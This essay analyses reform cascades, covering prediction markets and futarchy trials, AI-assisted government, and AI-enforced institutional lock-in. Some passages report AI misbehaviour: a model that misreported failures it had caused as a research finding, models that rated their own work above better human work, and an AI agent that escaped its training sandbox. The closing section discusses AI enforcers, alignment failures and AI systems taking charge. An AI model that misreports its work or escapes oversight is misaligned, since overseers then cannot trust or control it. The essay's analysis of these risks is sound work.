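The first large government prediction market project was the Policy Analysis Market, on which people would have bet on political and military developments in the Middle East. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded it from 2001. On 28 July 2003 two senators denounced it as a market in terrorism. The Pentagon cancelled it the next day, before trading began, so nobody found out whether its prices would have been accurate.

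The idea returned in a less provocative form. Hanson, one of the market's main designers, worked on forecasting markets for the research arm of the American intelligence agencies from 2010 to 2015, according to George Mason University's *Robin D. Hanson*. Google, Microsoft, the CIA and British intelligence analysts have also tried internal markets. According to the magazine Asterisk, these trials varied in success but were all small. In *Futarchy Futurism*, Hanson recalls that early prediction markets did best at jobs such as replacing focus groups, where managers weren't used to giving their own opinions.

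In Clearer Thinking's *Systems of governance built on prediction markets (with Robin Hanson)* (2023), Hanson explained this slow progress by arguing that social inventions usually go unadopted, so different people keep reinventing them. He also expects any design to need perhaps a dozen or two variations before one works. If so, the 2003 cancellation not only ended one project but also stopped people from learning which details mattered.

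Most of the recent trials of futarchy have been in decentralized autonomous organizations, or DAOs. These are online groups whose members hold digital tokens and usually vote in proportion to how many they own. The tokens have a public price, which gives traders a simple measure of success to bet on. MetaDAO, the best-known example, opened in November 2023. It decides each proposal with a pair of conditional markets in the token, like those in the bus-lane example. By early 2025 it had decided 62 proposals this way for nine organizations, including itself, according to *The State of Onchain Futarchy*, a survey by Galaxy, an investment firm with large holdings in digital currencies.

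MetaDAO used the process on its own rules almost immediately. In *Proposal 1*, its developer asked traders to approve a new version of the software that ran the markets. The new version would shorten the default trading period to three days so that people could learn from decisions sooner. This is the most direct example in these histories of a decision process being used to evaluate a change to itself.

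But traders didn't fully control the change. The developer warned them that they couldn't check in the usual way that the new program matched the published code, so they would have to trust that he hadn't hidden a way to steal the funds. People outside the market also still hold important powers. Any three of six key holders can cancel proposals and upgrade the software, according to Blockworks, a news and data company that covers digital currencies. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) makes the related point that a handful of people may decide what question a market is used to answer and which values it serves. The market hasn't replaced discussion, either. *DAOs of Collective Intelligence* (2024) quotes a suggestion that members shame anyone who opens a market without first discussing the proposal.

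The results of individual decisions are mixed. Galaxy reports that one trader allegedly spent $250,000 trying to push a proposal through MetaDAO's market and failed, which suggests that manipulation can be expensive. Galaxy also praises the market that governed mtnCapital, an investment fund that raised about $5.2 million in 2025. Traders rejected every proposed investment, approved only plans to buy back the fund's tokens, and eventually dissolved the fund and returned the money.

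That may have protected the investors, as Galaxy says. A less flattering explanation is that when a fund's tokens trade for less than the cash behind them, returning the cash raises their price, so traders have a reason to prefer that to almost any investment. A decision process that follows a token's price can end the organization that adopted it, which would prevent any further reforms.

Ownership can still matter as much as information. In one organization that used MetaDAO's markets, traders approved a group's offer to buy out the other token holders at 15 cents a token. Solana Compass, a website that covers the blockchain MetaDAO runs on, notes that the group already held a large enough stake to discourage opposition.

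### A trial against a committee

In 2025 Optimism, an organization that funds software for the Ethereum blockchain, compared a forecasting market with its usual grants committee. Each chose five of the same 22 projects for grants meant to attract deposits to the projects' software over the next 84 days. More than 4,000 of the accounts that signed up appeared to be bots, which left 430 forecasters, all trading with play money.

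The market and the committee had two selections in common. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that deposits in the market's selections grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits in the committee's. But one project accounted for most of the gap, and the committee had ranked it sixth, one point short of selection. The market's selections included the two best performers and also the worst.

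The market's prices were poor forecasts. They implied that the five winners would attract a total of about $239 million, but one commenter put the actual increase at about $31 million. Play money may explain some of the error, since traders lost nothing by being too optimistic. The projects also had an incentive to bid up their own prices to win a grant.

A committee member complained that the comparison was unfair, because the committee normally studies detailed applications and this time had little more than a list of names. Optimism replied that the committee had been free to run its usual process. The member suggested random selection as a better comparison, which is a good idea, because if five picked at random had done just as well, neither method would have added much.

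Optimism's later *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* strengthens that doubt. It found that projects' growth before the grants seemed to explain their growth afterwards. Both methods may therefore have picked projects that were already growing instead of those that would benefit most from a grant. The trial included too few projects to settle this, and it gives Optimism only weak grounds for replacing its committee.

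Other organizations use markets to inform decisions but not to make them, which is closer to the council's forecasting panel. In February 2026, 99.8 per cent of votes at GnosisDAO supported a nine-month trial that displays a market's estimate beside each official proposal. The chief executive of Futarchy Labs, kas.eth, proposed the trial in *GIP-145*, and Hanson is the company's chief scientist. Velora runs a similar trial, which under *PIP-72* gives a recommendation only when the two prices differ by at least 1 per cent.

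The Gnosis trial began with a market on whether approving the trial would raise the token's price. This was an honest attempt to apply the method to itself, but people who like such markets are also the most likely to trade in them. One of the trial's main tests compares a market's estimates with the token's price a day after the vote. That price only reflects the option members chose, so a market could pass the test even if its estimates for the other option were wrong.

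Filecoin, another blockchain project, ran prediction markets on which projects would receive the most and least money in a funding round. The markets predicted a committee's decision rather than its effects. *Resolving the Filecoin RetroPGF Round 2 Prediction Markets* reports that traders were much more interested in the likely winners. A council that wants to know which proposals to drop would need to pay people to trade on the likely losers.

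### How far the markets have spread

By October 2026, decision markets governed $50.5 million across 22 DAOs, according to Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*. That is more than twice as many organizations as MetaDAO served in early 2025, but the average amount governed was only $2.3 million per DAO.

Many of the newer users started out with a decision market instead of replacing something else. According to Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report*, six projects raised money through MetaDAO in that quarter, compared with one in each earlier quarter of 2025. Existing organizations have been more cautious. Sanctum and Ore moved fully to markets, but Jito and Drift kept their token votes alongside them, according to Blockworks' *Futarchy needs ‘one great success’ to become Solana’s go-to governance model*. In the same article, MetaDAO's founder admitted that he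 had underestimated how hard the system would be to learn.

This supports Hanson's forecast of gradual spread between similar organizations. It doesn't show that early results persuaded the later adopters, because many DAOs were already unhappy with voting. Weiss (2026), in *Crypto’s most controversial governance idea is making a comeback*, quotes an investor who concluded after ten years of such experiments that direct democracy was a bad idea. A few large token holders often decide the votes. People who had lost faith in token voting might have tried markets even if no one else had succeeded with them.

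A few trials have taken place outside digital currencies. Notes to an interview on the podcast *Crazy Wisdom* mention one at an American businessman's company in the 1980s and a recent one at an agency based in India. Wider use may also meet more political resistance. Minnesota recently made prediction markets a crime, as part of a broader reaction against betting sites (Jaffee, Puccini and Hanson, *Robin Hanson on Prediction Markets, Gambling, and the Future of Forecasting*, 2026). Opponents of sports betting could end up restricting markets used to advise companies or city councils, much as the senators' objection to bets on terrorism ended the Pentagon's project.

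### What usually followed

The most common sequel to a reform was more of the same reform, for new people or in new places.

| First reform | Main sequel | Did the sequel need the first reform? | What opponents undid or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider British vote | More voters | Probably in 1884 and 1928 | Decades of further proposals |
| New Zealand's economic reforms | A new electoral system | Probably, as a reaction | Return to a proportional system's predecessor failed in 2011 |
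| Base-closure commission | Similar commissions for other programmes | Partly, but most failed | Any round after 2005 |
| Ranked-choice voting | More cities and two states | Mostly copying | Local adoptions, then whole states |
| Decision markets | More online organizations | Mostly copying, with some self-amendment | The Pentagon's market in 2003 |

In New Zealand, unlike in the other cases, economic reforms led to a different kind of reform, largely because they made people angry. Elsewhere, a first reform sometimes removed an obstacle or supplied a useful tool, but the next large step usually came only after a war or an election, or when a party expected to gain from it. None of the five cases shows a sustained run in which people used each improved process to choose the next improvement. MetaDAO came closest, but it was changing the details of a process it already had.

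The choice of cases limits what we can conclude. All five are well known because of a dramatic success, reversal or scandal. A city that improved its budget hearings in 1975 would not have become famous for quietly improving several other procedures afterwards, or for doing nothing more. Also, in none of the five did incumbents reject the first reform because they feared the second.

Time also affects the comparison, because Britain's sequence of reforms spans 96 years, while most of the decision markets are less than three years old. Someone judging the British reform after three years would have seen one follow-up, the elected town councils, and might have expected many more soon, but the next extension of the parliamentary vote took another 32 years.

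The five cases are also not equally good tests of the cascade argument. Extending the vote, proportional representation and ranked ballots mostly change whose preferences count. The base commission worked by stopping legislators from protecting their own districts. Only the decision markets were meant mainly to help people better judge what a proposal would do, and they are the newest and smallest of the five.

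## AI assistance as the first reform

A council that wants better judgements can now ask an AI system instead of hiring a forecasting panel or attracting traders to a betting market. The AI system costs much less and can answer the same day. AI could also help with parts of reform that a forecasting panel doesn't address, such as getting nine people to agree or making sure that a new rule takes effect.

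An AI-assisted institution depends on AI systems for advice, forecasts, mediation, administration or decisions. A council whose members use a chatbot to tidy up their emails doesn't qualify, because it would work much the same without the chatbot. The five roles matter at different steps of a reform cascade.

| Role of AI | Step it could speed up | What it leaves to people |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Finding proposals | Deciding which problems matter |
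| Forecasting | Judging proposals | Choosing goals and acting on the forecast |
| Mediation | Winning agreement | Deciding who takes part, and voting |
| Administration | Carrying reforms out | Writing the rules and hearing appeals |
| Delegated decision | Adoption, by skipping the vote | Deciding what to delegate and when to take it back |

### Finding and judging proposals

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, has tested how well models do the kind of work an adviser does. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing a chart or drafting a short research article (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It marked the results against the standards it sets for its staff, so a score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

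In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two best models averaged 65 per cent. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A council using AI to design a new budget process might similarly get plenty of good ideas but no draft it could safely adopt.

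Newer models did better in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent, but that none of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Scores are rising so fast that some of the remaining failures may not last long. Epoch had already dropped a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

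Hong also found that the models tended to rate their own output above better work by people, which matters more for a cascade. If a council asked such a model whether to replace the model with a citizens' assembly, its answer might show the bias Hanson worries about, in which an institution favours others like itself.

The evidence on forecasting is stronger. Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that an AI forecaster is usually a general model, such as Claude or ChatGPT, with added software that takes it through a long research process. One founder told him that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on a betting market in seven months. Stories like this are weak evidence, because people whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it.

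Tournaments are a fairer test. The forecasting website Metaculus has bots and professional forecasters answer the same questions. In summer 2026, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Chance could easily produce a gap of this size (p = 0.935), though four of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points.

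The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI agents had become statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its own test. De Neufville (2026) discusses the result in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. He works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he wrote that the best models couldn't compete with the best people.

A team of all 274 Metaculus bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so a council's choice of systems matters a lot. The council can learn which systems to use only by keeping a record of their past forecasts, as it did for its panel.

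AI forecasting could remove one obstacle to a cascade, the limited time of human analysts. A panel of three analysts will usually assess bus lanes before questions of procedure. With an AI forecaster, the council could get a forecast for every proposal, including a dozen versions of its own standing orders. But questions in forecasting tournaments are mostly about what will happen, and they are resolved fairly soon. Good results on them, like good forecasts of printer sales, don't show that a system can judge what a new rule would cause over 20 years.

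### Winning agreement

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) describes the best-known trial of AI mediation. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind called their system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. More than 5,700 people in Britain took part, mostly in groups of about five.

Each member of a group privately wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model then drafted many possible group statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank them, and the system chose the draft that did best in a simulated election. The members criticized this draft in writing, and the system used their criticisms to revise it.

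Participants preferred the AI system's statements to those of a human mediator 56 per cent of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points, which Tessler and colleagues calculated was like four people in 100 changing sides on an evenly divided question. They got similar results in an online citizens' assembly of about 200 people chosen to resemble the British population.

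These gains are modest, and the human mediators were other participants, not professionals. Nobody in the groups stood to lose money or office. Such a system could probably help council members who disagree about a bus lane because they have misunderstood each other. It would help much less when they disagree about their own electoral districts, because a well-worded statement doesn't change who would lose a seat. At best, it might find a package that more of them could accept.

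The team followed the trial with an essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2025), which argued that AI might let many more people take part without making their discussions shallower. A public exercise in Bowling Green, Kentucky, gave some idea of what that could look like, although it used different software. In early 2025 nearly 8,000 residents submitted ideas for the area's future and voted on each other's, casting over a million votes. AI tools from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, sorted and summarized the results. More than 2,000 ideas had the support of at least 80 per cent of those who voted on them.

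No local government can carry out 2,000 ideas. Somebody has to choose among them, find the money and do the work, so the exercise moved the difficulty from finding agreement to acting on it.

### Administration and delegated decisions

AI help with administration may do more for a reform cascade than AI help with forecasting, though it gets less attention. The American cities in the nudge-unit trials adopted two thirds of the changes to existing letters but very few of those that needed a new letter. If software had made new letters as easy to keep sending as old ones, and cities had adopted two thirds of those changes too, they would have adopted about 49 of the 73 tested changes instead of 20. This estimate is optimistic, because software wouldn't make a department's leaders care more about the problem a letter addresses, such as unpaid fines.

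Governments are adopting AI quickly. The US Government Accountability Office reported in July 2025 that AI uses at 11 federal agencies had nearly doubled, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Uses of generative AI, which produces text or images, rose from 32 to 282.

The number of times officials use AI is a poor measure of how much it helps them. In a British trial, 20,000 officials used Microsoft's Copilot assistant for three months in late 2024 and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. But when Britain's Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own trial of Copilot in 2025, it found no robust evidence that the time saved was making staff more productive. An official who finishes a memo early may still have to wait three weeks for someone to approve it.

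Few of these uses seem to concern how governments make decisions. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, examined 200 examples of government AI in *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The examples were more common in public services than in policy evaluation or civil service reform, where AI would have to be used for a cascade to happen.

Delegation goes furthest because the system's output takes effect without a vote. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister named an AI system, Diella, as minister for public procurement and said it would make government contracts free of corruption. Even if such a system scored every bid fairly, people would still decide what to buy, what counts as a good bid and who may change the software. Like a binding betting market, delegation could remove the delay between a recommendation and its adoption. But the council would have to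 approve it first, and members who refuse to follow forecasts are unlikely to vote to make them binding.

### How quickly institutions could improve

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. He was less confident about politics, but suggested that AI could make courts more impartial, help people find common ground and give citizens better access to public services. He accepted that human institutions would slow these gains at first, and expected intelligence to provide ways around them over time.

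In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), who study AI and its effects on society, also expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. They disagree about the pace of that transformation because they think the speed of human and organizational change will limit AI's effects more than the speed of technical progress will.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a typical council reform takes 24 months: 2 to find a proposal, 4 to judge it, 6 to win agreement and 12 to carry it out.

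| What AI speeds up | Total time | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 months | 1.0 times |
| Finding and judging, tenfold | 18.6 months | 1.3 times |
| The same, and agreement twofold | 15.6 months | 1.5 times |
| The same, and carrying out twofold | 9.6 months | 2.5 times |

A tenfold improvement in the steps where AI is strongest speeds up the whole reform by less than a third. Even instant advice and perfect forecasts would leave 18 months of work.

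More proposals don't necessarily produce more reforms. In the earlier model of a run of reforms, four new proposals led to half a further reform on average (r = 0.5). Suppose AI raises the number of proposals to 12, but the council still has time to pass only as many as before. Its enactment rate falls from a quarter to a twelfth, and r stays at 0.5.

Some of the delay is also useful. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes a tool sold by Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's internal checks but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, so a hospital that had spent a year testing it first would have lost very little.

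But Kapoor and colleagues think slow institutions could be changed. When people predict that AI will cure most diseases, a common reply is that clinical trials take years however fast a computer finds new drugs. Kapoor and colleagues think the reply is correct but want people to also ask how to make trials faster. In the timetable, carrying out a reform takes half of the total time at the start and nearly two thirds once AI has sped up finding and judging reforms, so anyone who can shorten that step then has more to gain by doing so.

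AI assistance could start a cascade by making it more obvious how much the remaining obstacles delay decisions. But that doesn't secure the votes to remove them, and the people who run the slow steps may like them as they are.

The evidence on city letters and government use favours Kapoor and colleagues, at least for institutions that need many people's consent. The rapid view is more plausible for an organization whose owner can order a change and have software carry it out the next day. A family firm, for example, could reorganize its purchasing several times before a council finished consulting on its standing orders.

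### How dependence develops

Like any first reform, AI assistance could last without leading to further reforms. It has the usual increasing returns, and a few features that make it harder to give up.

One risk is the loss of human skill. The clearest evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to point out possible growths (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the system arrived, they used it for only some patients.

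Budzyń and colleagues looked only at colonoscopies done without AI. In the three months before the AI system was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients. Allowing for chance, the true drop was probably between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

The doctors may have got used to the system and started to look less carefully, but this wasn't an experiment, so the patients or the workload may have changed at the same time. Doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of the patients they examined with AI, which is also lower than before and is one reason to suspect such a change. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, so they may instead have become less attentive, which is easier to reverse. Repeating the study at centres that introduce AI at different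 times would help separate these explanations.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) gives firmer evidence about learning, from a randomized experiment with beginners. Some of nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students were given a chatbot for maths practice. They solved 48 per cent more practice problems correctly than students without it, but scored 17 per cent lower than those students in a later exam taken without the chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. This suggests that a council could keep its analysts' skills by having them write their own forecasts for some proposals before they see the AI system's.

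The city also adapts its records and procedures to the system. Departments start writing proposals in the format it processes best, and grant rules come to require a minimum score from it. The council might still be building on its first system ten years later, even if it chose that system quickly. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) suggests that early decisions about how organizations deploy AI may have lasting consequences for who benefits from it.

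Relying on one AI supplier can end up costing more than keeping the panel. Suppose the council replaces its panel, which costs $100,000 a year, with an AI forecasting service that costs $20,000. While the panel existed, the supplier couldn't charge more than $100,000 without losing the contract. Once the panel is dismissed, setting up a new one would cost $400,000, or $40,000 a year spread over ten years, on top of the $100,000 a year to run it. The supplier could then charge up to $140,000 a year before a new panel became the cheaper option.

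Competition between AI companies protects the council as long as it owns its records and can move them. If moving them to a rival service costs $50,000 and the rival charges $20,000, the present supplier can charge only about $25,000.

The state-owned British Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon, supplied by the Japanese company Fujitsu, that recorded false shortfalls at local branches. Courts convicted more than 900 branch operators in cases that relied on its figures. In December 2019 a High Court judge ruled that Horizon contained bugs, errors and defects, but the Post Office was still using it in 2025 because its attempts to build a replacement had failed.

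People may also defer to a system even when they have the skill to overrule it. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 breast scans alongside ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced readers were right 82 per cent of the time when the supplied rating was correct, but only 46 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The least experienced were right only 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. A council official has a further reason to defer, because an official who wrongly overrules a forecast will have to explain why, while one who follows it can blame the software.

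### A system that outlasted the evidence against it

Australia's Robodebt scheme combined several of these problems, although it used simple arithmetic instead of modern AI. From 2016 the government automatically compared the earnings people had reported to the welfare agency with annual income figures from the tax office. Where the two differed, it often divided the annual figure evenly across the year's 26 fortnights and demanded repayment of any benefits that appeared overpaid based on that average.

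Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. The tax office would correctly record A$26,000 for the year. Averaging turns that into A$1,000 in every fortnight, so the person appears to have been working while claiming benefits, and the system issues a debt that the person doesn't owe.

Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that this use of averages was not lawful. By 2017 newspapers had reported many false debts, and members of an appeals tribunal had begun to rule against the method in individual cases. The department didn't appeal, so no higher court considered the question, and the department kept sending out debts. It didn't stop relying on averages alone until November 2019, when a court case was about to test the practice. By then it had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

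A royal commission reported in 2023 on how the scheme had lasted. The government had already counted the expected savings in its budget, so ending the scheme would have left a gap. Staff had previously asked employers for records in many of these cases, but the new procedure required people to find their own payslips, some of them years old. The harm from errors therefore fell mostly on people who couldn't change the system. The agency had plenty of evidence that its process was failing, but people with power over the process had reasons to ignore that evidence.

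### When skipping the checks pays

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, models how many people could come to rely on AI while its results get worse. The model extends Arthur's account of competing technologies. Each person who relies on AI gets a payoff of

U = P(n)/C + rn

where n is the number of users, P(n) is the success rate of their work, C is the cost of the effort it takes and r is the gain from each further user, for example because colleagues share the same tools.

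Hila gives no numbers, so this example uses invented values of P = 0.9 − 0.004n, C = 0.5 and r = 0.01. With almost no users, the payoff is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. With 100 users, it is 0.5/0.5 + 1 = 2.0. Each additional user lowers the payoff by 0.008 through worse results but raises it by 0.01 through coordination, so people keep joining even as the success rate falls from 90 to 50 per cent. If the users are city officials, they all judge themselves better off, but residents get the wrong decision half the time.

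This result depends heavily on the assumptions. Dividing success by effort assumes people would accept half the success rate for half the effort, which may be true of routine emails but not of bridge inspections. The coordination gain also has to be large enough. If r were 0.005, the payoff would fall from 1.8 to 1.5 as everyone joined.

The most questionable assumption is that more users make the results worse. Hila argues that errors spread and people lose the ability to spot them, but doesn't measure either effect. In the formula, quality falls with every new user, but Hila writes in the accompanying text that it may rise at first and fall only beyond some threshold. The model also holds the technology fixed. If AI systems improve faster than their users lose skill, quality could rise with the number of users.

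The formula leaves out the choice between checking the system's output and accepting it, which Hila discusses separately. One way to add this choice is to assume that all 100 people use AI and that n counts only those who skip the checks. Everyone then gets the full coordination gain of 1. Checking raises the effort required from 0.5 to 0.75, but errors spread through shared records, so one person's checks mostly protect other people.

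| This person | The other 99 | Success rate | Payoff to this person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks | Check | 90% | 2.20 |
| Skips | Check | 89.6% | 2.79 |
| Checks | Skip | 50.4% | 1.67 |
| Skips | Skip | 50% | 2.00 |

Each person does better by skipping, whatever the others do, so everyone skips and gets 2.00, although they would all get 2.20 if they all checked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is how Hila describes the conflict between careful and careless use. Someone who starts out careful ends up skipping too, because checking alone leaves them worse off.

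Hila suggests two ways out. Members of a small group can discuss what counts as responsible use and hold each other to it. A larger organization can require people to disclose their AI use and record their sources, and can audit the results. With these numbers, a penalty of 0.6 for skipping would make checking the better choice whatever the others did. But the auditors must be able to recognize bad work, so an organization should introduce the rule before its staff lose that skill. Hila also thinks a lasting minority of careful users might prevent the worst outcome even without a rule.

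The model leaves out how the people who suffer from the errors might respond. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticizes accounts of a gradual loss of human control for including only feedback that makes things worse. Jedlička expects some people to organize against AI and others to organize in its defence, causing the technology's spread to change direction or reverse in places.

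Robodebt ended partly because welfare recipients, journalists and lawyers fought it. That was easier than fighting a modern AI system would be, because anyone with the payslips and a calculator could show that a debt was wrong. Residents who doubted an AI forecast about their bus lane couldn't check it that way. They would need their own forecasters, or access to a rival system that didn't make the same mistakes.

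## When advanced AI could make an institution very hard to reverse

The officials who ran Robodebt answered to judges, ministers and voters, any of whom could make them stop. Some researchers think advanced AI could run an institution that answers to nobody and lasts for millions of years. If they are right, it matters a great deal whether a first reform leaves people able to reverse it.

### Storing goals and carrying them out

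Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) make the most detailed argument that advanced AI could make an institution very hard to reverse, in *AGI and Lock-in*. They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They claim only that such an institution would be possible, not that anyone is likely to build one.

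An institution that advanced AI made very hard to reverse would start with a record of what its founders want. A written constitution leaves out most of what its writers thought, and later readers can't ask them about new cases, just as nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about gene editing. With AGI, founders could store a mind instead of a text. This might be a digital copy of a human brain, or an AI system that had spent years asking the founders how they would handle difficult cases. Later generations could describe a new case to the stored mind and get a mostly clear answer.

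The record also has to survive. Suppose each copy of a stored bit has a 1 per cent chance of damage every year, independently of the other copies. If the institution keeps three copies and uses the majority value, the chance of a wrong reading after one year is about 1 in 3,400. With 11 copies, it is about 1 in 2 billion. If the institution also repairs damaged copies every year, the chance of an error over a million years is less than 1 in 2,000 with 11 copies. An earthquake could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would spread them around the world.

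The institution also needs someone to carry out its goals. Human staff have wishes of their own, but AGI systems could do every job the institution depended on, including policing and power generation. This works only if the systems are "aligned", meaning that they competently pursue the intended goals and never deliberately work against them. Finnveden and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to guarantee this, but they argue that the institution's founders would face an easier problem than AI companies do, because the systems would need only human-level ability. The systems could also be slow and expensive, since a dominant institution could ban better ones.

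Acting in the world requires learning, which could alter the goals of even aligned systems. For an important decision, the institution could restart several unchanged copies of the original mind, present the facts to each in a different order and compare their answers. It could also have systems that had learned little supervise those that had learned a lot. As a last resort, it could refuse to consider any argument that unsettled its systems, or stop scientific and philosophical research altogether.

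Finally, the institution has to survive its enemies. Finnveden and colleagues assume that one country, alliance or world government already has uncontested military and economic power. That government or alliance would have to stop anyone else from building weapons of mass destruction, growing into a rival or escaping into space. This might require little surveillance, but they also consider an extreme case in which an AI system watches every person constantly. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year for each person watched. No government could have afforded that. If prices fell sixfold every decade, the slowest rate Finnveden and colleagues cite, the cost would be about $2,400 a year per person after 20 years.

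They are most confident that an institution could last millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by keeping everything the same. They cite an estimate that a natural disaster has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying civilization this century. At that rate, even a civilization no tougher than today's would survive natural disasters for a million years on average. They also think it more likely than not that a society could last trillions of years if it met no aliens, though they give 20 per cent as a more cautious estimate.

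Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and defence solid and the one about goals less certain. The defence argument looks solid partly because they assume the hardest part, which is that someone has already won uncontested power. Keeping that power may then be easy with millions of loyal AI systems.

### Constitutions and treaties that AI enforces

The philosopher William MacAskill, author of Forethought's essay on path dependence, applies this argument to a constitution. A dominant power could train an AGI system to understand the constitution and want to enforce it, then design every police and military robot to obey it. The power could later reload the original system to check whether newer ones were still faithful. MacAskill compares this to consulting the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton about the American constitution instead of the Supreme Court.

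Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way without either dominating the other. Each would need to inspect the other's AI systems and confirm that those systems would obey it. That would require much better methods for reading what goes on inside an AI system than exist now.

Enforcement of this kind could help a reform cascade begin. The elite, for example, had no reason to trust the middle class's promise of compensation. An AI system that controlled the treasury and would follow only the original agreement could make the promise believable, and the elite might then accept the first reform. But the system would still be paying the elite's descendants centuries later, even if everyone else had come to think the payments unjust.

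MacAskill also argues that rulers could build up to permanent control in stages. If they could expect to hold power for ten years, they might use that time to secure the next 20, and those 20 years to secure 40 more, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". If the rulers had a 10 per cent chance of losing power in each of these lengthening terms, they would have a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten terms, which is more than 10,000 years. If the risk started at 10 per cent and halved with each term, their chance of lasting forever would be about 81 per cent.

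The result depends on the terms getting longer. If every term lasted ten years and carried the same 10 per cent risk, the rulers would have only a 0.5 per cent chance of lasting 500 years. Most national constitutions have been short-lived, so few founders can have achieved anything like this doubling. The argument relies on AI making it possible.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) explain why people might have to make such commitments in a hurry. They expect AI to bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years, while human discussion and official timetables speed up much less. If the twentieth century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. They think aligned AI could help with many of the resulting decisions, but that agreements to share power may be feasible only if people work on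 them before AI progress accelerates.

That is a good reason to negotiate early but a poor reason to make the results permanent, because people who negotiate early know the least about what they are agreeing to. An early agreement could instead divide power for 20 years and then require the parties to negotiate again.

### Four conditions

These arguments suggest four conditions that would make an institution very hard to reverse:

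1. The institution controls its own amendment.
2. Its enforcers don't defect or die.
3. No rival can displace it.
4. People can no longer run things without it.

An institution that met the first three could survive even if nearly everyone wanted to get rid of it. The fourth can keep an institution in place without force, because removing it would do too much damage.

East Germany's ruling communist party controlled whether the country's system of government could be changed. It dominated the parliament, and from 1968 the constitution guaranteed its leading role. By 1989 the secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff in a country of 16 million people. But when some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October 1989, the security forces didn't open fire. The protests spread, the government opened the Berlin Wall a month later, and on 1 December the parliament deleted the guarantee.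 The party's control over the constitution had depended on police and soldiers who were willing to protect it, and on the Soviet Union, which had sent tanks to crush an uprising in 1953 but didn't intervene in 1989.

By contrast, most of Nazi Germany's army and police kept fighting, and foreign armies destroyed the regime 12 years into what its leaders had said would be a thousand-year Reich.

AI enforcers might have fired on the protesters in Leipzig, and they wouldn't age. Their loyalty would probably matter more than their lifespan. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing, which implies that most dictators lose power for other reasons.

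Nobody can yet rely on that loyalty. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from the restricted computer system used for its training. Making copies of an AI doesn't solve this problem the way backup copies solve the problem of damaged data. If 11 judges each have an independent 1 per cent chance of misreading the constitution, a majority will almost never misread it. But if all 11 are copies of one system with a 1 per cent chance of a hidden flaw, the chance that all 11 are wrong is still 1 per cent.

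A flaw in the enforcers could therefore stop an institution from keeping its founders' goals, but people wouldn't necessarily regain control. Finnveden and colleagues expect that if AI systems stopped serving anyone's intended goals, the systems themselves might end up in charge.

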